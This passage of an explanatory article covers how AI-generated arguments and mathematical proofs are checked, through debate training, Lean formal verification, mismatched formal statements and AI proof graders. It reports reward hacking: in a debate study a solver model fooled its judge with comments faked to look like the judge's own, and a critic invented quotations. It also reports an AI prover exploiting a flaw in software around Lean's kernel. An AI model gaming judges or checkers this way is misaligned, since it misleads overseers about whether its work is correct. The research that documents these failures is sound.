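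*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, which people already have strong beliefs about. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, judges were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

### Training models to win

Choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a model than training it to win. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment warns that on questions that are hard to verify, models may become compelling faster than they become accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for this effect in a study titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Unlike OpenAI's prover-verifier training, theirs did not need known answers,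 and the researchers used those answers only to measure the results.

When the solver was rewarded on its own, it learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. The judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial, and the solver's accuracy fell after an early peak.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If r is the share of the judge's eight votes that go to the solver, then

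solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% without later collapsing. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on known answers. The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

Competition alone didn't produce this benefit. When the judge instead chose between two solutions, with no critic, the solver learned to fool the judge even faster than it did working alone. A judge can compare two polished solutions without either one revealing the other's mistakes.

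The critic didn't always expose real mistakes either. In early tests it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to a maximum of up to 150 words stopped this. The researchers also weakened the judge by making it decide without reasoning first and in fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, often in bold type or capitals. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver began to use some of the same tricks.

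Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a restriction such as a word limit also affects honest critics, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

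## Machine-checked proofs: verification that ignores the prose

In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, critics swayed an AI judge with capital letters and invented quotations. Neither trick would work on a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof justifies every step from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so no step depends on a reader's judgment. Persuasive wording can't get a false step past Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, but Lean can't check whether people gave it the right statement.

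### How Lean checks a step

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof using simple rules. For example, it accepts Q if it is given a proof that P implies Q and a proof of the same statement P. People and AI models can use any other software to find a proof, because the kernel should reject any incorrect proof that software produces. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) traces this design to Robin Milner, who created a programming language in which only the kernel could produce theorems.

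In Lean, the factors of 8,051 take one line:

```
example : 83 * 97 = 8051 := rfl
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof here is `rfl`, which means both sides have the same value when the kernel computes them. If the factors were 73 and 107, the kernel would reject the line, because their product is 7,811. A writer could add a comment that the result is obvious to any expert, but Lean discards comments before the kernel checks the proof.

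The kernel also rejects correct arguments that leave out steps, even steps that any mathematician would skip. Filling in the missing steps by hand is slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has made this much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI generated in 11 days.

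Kernels can have bugs, like any software. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and a separate checker because each had a different bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Developers fixed the kernel within days. Lean now ships with four extra kernels, one of which has its own proof of consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

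Breitner, who created that kernel, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three "proofs" from an AI prover that relied on a flaw in the software around the kernel, which kept the kernel from properly checking them. These accounts may be compatible, since training can reinforce a trick that gets proofs accepted even if the model never searched for a bug.

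### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives this example of a formal statement:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The Lean line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. People would probably notice the mistake when nobody could prove it. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it can be mistaken for a solution to a harder problem.

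That happened with problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In November 2025, the AI prover Aristotle solved a formal version of the problem on its own. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) on Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, Kevin Buzzard wanted someone to confirm the statement before people got excited. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended.

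Accounts differ on where the mistake came from. Ammanamanchi and colleagues blame the translation into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind collection that supplied the statement, says the statement contained an unintended extra condition that the proof didn't need. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, Erdős left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. If so, even a perfect translation of what he wrote could have differed from the problem he intended.

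Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that such ambiguity is common enough that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had to work out the most sensible version of some problems. AI first proved one reading of problem 728, which was vaguely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how people on the website's forum then settled on the intended reading, which AI also proved.

Mismatches can also arise when the formal proof covers only part of a paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those, the paper's main theorem doesn't appear in the code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code may assume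 that Lean has checked its main result.

### Finding mismatches

Some mismatches follow patterns that software can look for. With Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and so is 2 ÷ 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to search for such mismatches in 13 versions of five sets of test problems. The programs gave 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with proof that a statement was impossible to prove or was true only because its conditions could never hold. The researchers corrected 20 faulty statements that two AI provers had failed to prove. One prover then proved three of them and the other proved two.

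Language models can compare a formal statement with the original wording, but they raise many false alarms. On problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. These figures and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply that it raised an alarm in about half of the checks where nothing was wrong. It can help experts decide where to look but can't replace them.

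Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* also test their definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and their successes mostly reveal mistakes in the statements themselves. Contributors have fixed 291 such mistakes so far. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had changed slightly in meaning, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than they should have been.

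The largest theorems may depend on too many definitions for anyone to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in one of those definitions would probably make the theorem false.

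### A correct formal proof of a faulty argument

Even when the formal statement matches the written one, the formal proof may not follow the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the formal proof might conclude that the written one was sound.

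This can mislead researchers too. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that the researchers found a gap in ChatGPT's draft proof after Aristotle had finished the formal version. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to discover that Aristotle had repaired the gap.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written argument still needs its own review. They also prove that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this result concerns the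 hardest imaginable cases and doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### AI graders that read the prose

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and a language model can grade those directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists a proof's faults and then gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had already graded the training proofs, and the verifier earned

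1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward in full even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it leaves out a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but reports a nonexistent sign error, gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the verifier's score. They multiplied the second model's rating by the original reward, so an invented fault could reduce the total to zero. Like the tests with planted errors, this makes it harder for a verifier to do well by finding fault indiscriminately.

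The average quality rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its proof scores did not change. The second model also supplied these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write criticisms that the second model rates highly.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. The proof accounts for 76% of its reward, and an honest and accurate assessment accounts for the other 24%. If the model writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why it is worthless, it can earn 0.24, but if it calls the same proof perfect, it earns nothing. A flawed proof can still earn full marks if the verifier misses the flaws.

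The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. While searching for solutions, it checked each proof up to 64 times. If each check had an independent 20% chance of catching a fault, the chance of all 64 missing it would be less than one in a million. But repeated checks don't help with a kind of fault that the verifier can't recognise.

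Later results on unsolved problems were much less impressive. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's system Aletheia used AI to screen written solutions to 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Experts then graded 200 candidate solutions. According to a discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct".

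The screening may have been better than this suggests, because even a fairly good grader passes mostly wrong solutions when correct ones are rare. For example, if 70 out of 700 solutions were correct, a grader that accepted 90% of the correct ones and 22% of the others would pass 63 correct solutions and about 137 flawed ones.

Formal proof could close only part of the gap between 200 candidate solutions and 13 real successes, although *LeanMarathon* presents it as the way to close that gap. Lean could have exposed the 137 flawed solutions. The other 50 unsuccessful ones were technically correct, so a person would still have had to decide whether they proved anything worthwhile.

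### Correct results that few people understand

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule that moves its points. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

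The next day, Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported that the machine check had succeeded. Go Check Yourself then ran the proof through three checkers for its independent audit, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and all three accepted it. The auditors also traced the definitions to make sure that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a looser definition could have made an old result look new. Finally, the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the proof.

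All of these checks can succeed without anyone understanding why the operator works. Readers who want to understand it can use a separate step-by-step explanation by the mathematician Cătălin Badea. A hard-to-follow text can also contain a valid idea. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the original text of ChatGPT's successful proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it.

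STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to submit a video explaining their work, to show that they understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 meeting, says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20–30 minute talk by an author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Each author may submit at most five papers, yet STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

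A recorded talk is weaker evidence of understanding than live answers to questions, because an author could memorize a script written by AI. Smooth delivery might also impress reviewers for the same reasons smooth prose does, although STOC tells them to ignore production quality. The committee describes the rules as experiments.

### Questions that a kernel can't settle

Formal proof can also verify software, but only against a specification of what the program should do. In an example from de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026), AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that only copied its input would also satisfy it.

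Most other questions depend on facts about the world. Whether a drug will help a patient doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics, and "help" has no agreed formal definition. Someone could enter the medical evidence into Lean as extra axioms and derive a recommendation from them. The kernel would check the derivation but not the evidence, where a mistake is more likely.

Partial checks can still catch some errors. Running a program shows what it does with particular inputs, but if a bug affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. Similarly, if a report says that a clinic's new booking system cut waiting times by 20%, from 50 days to 40, a program can confirm the percentage, but somebody still has to check the two waiting times against the clinic's records and find out whether the booking system caused the change.
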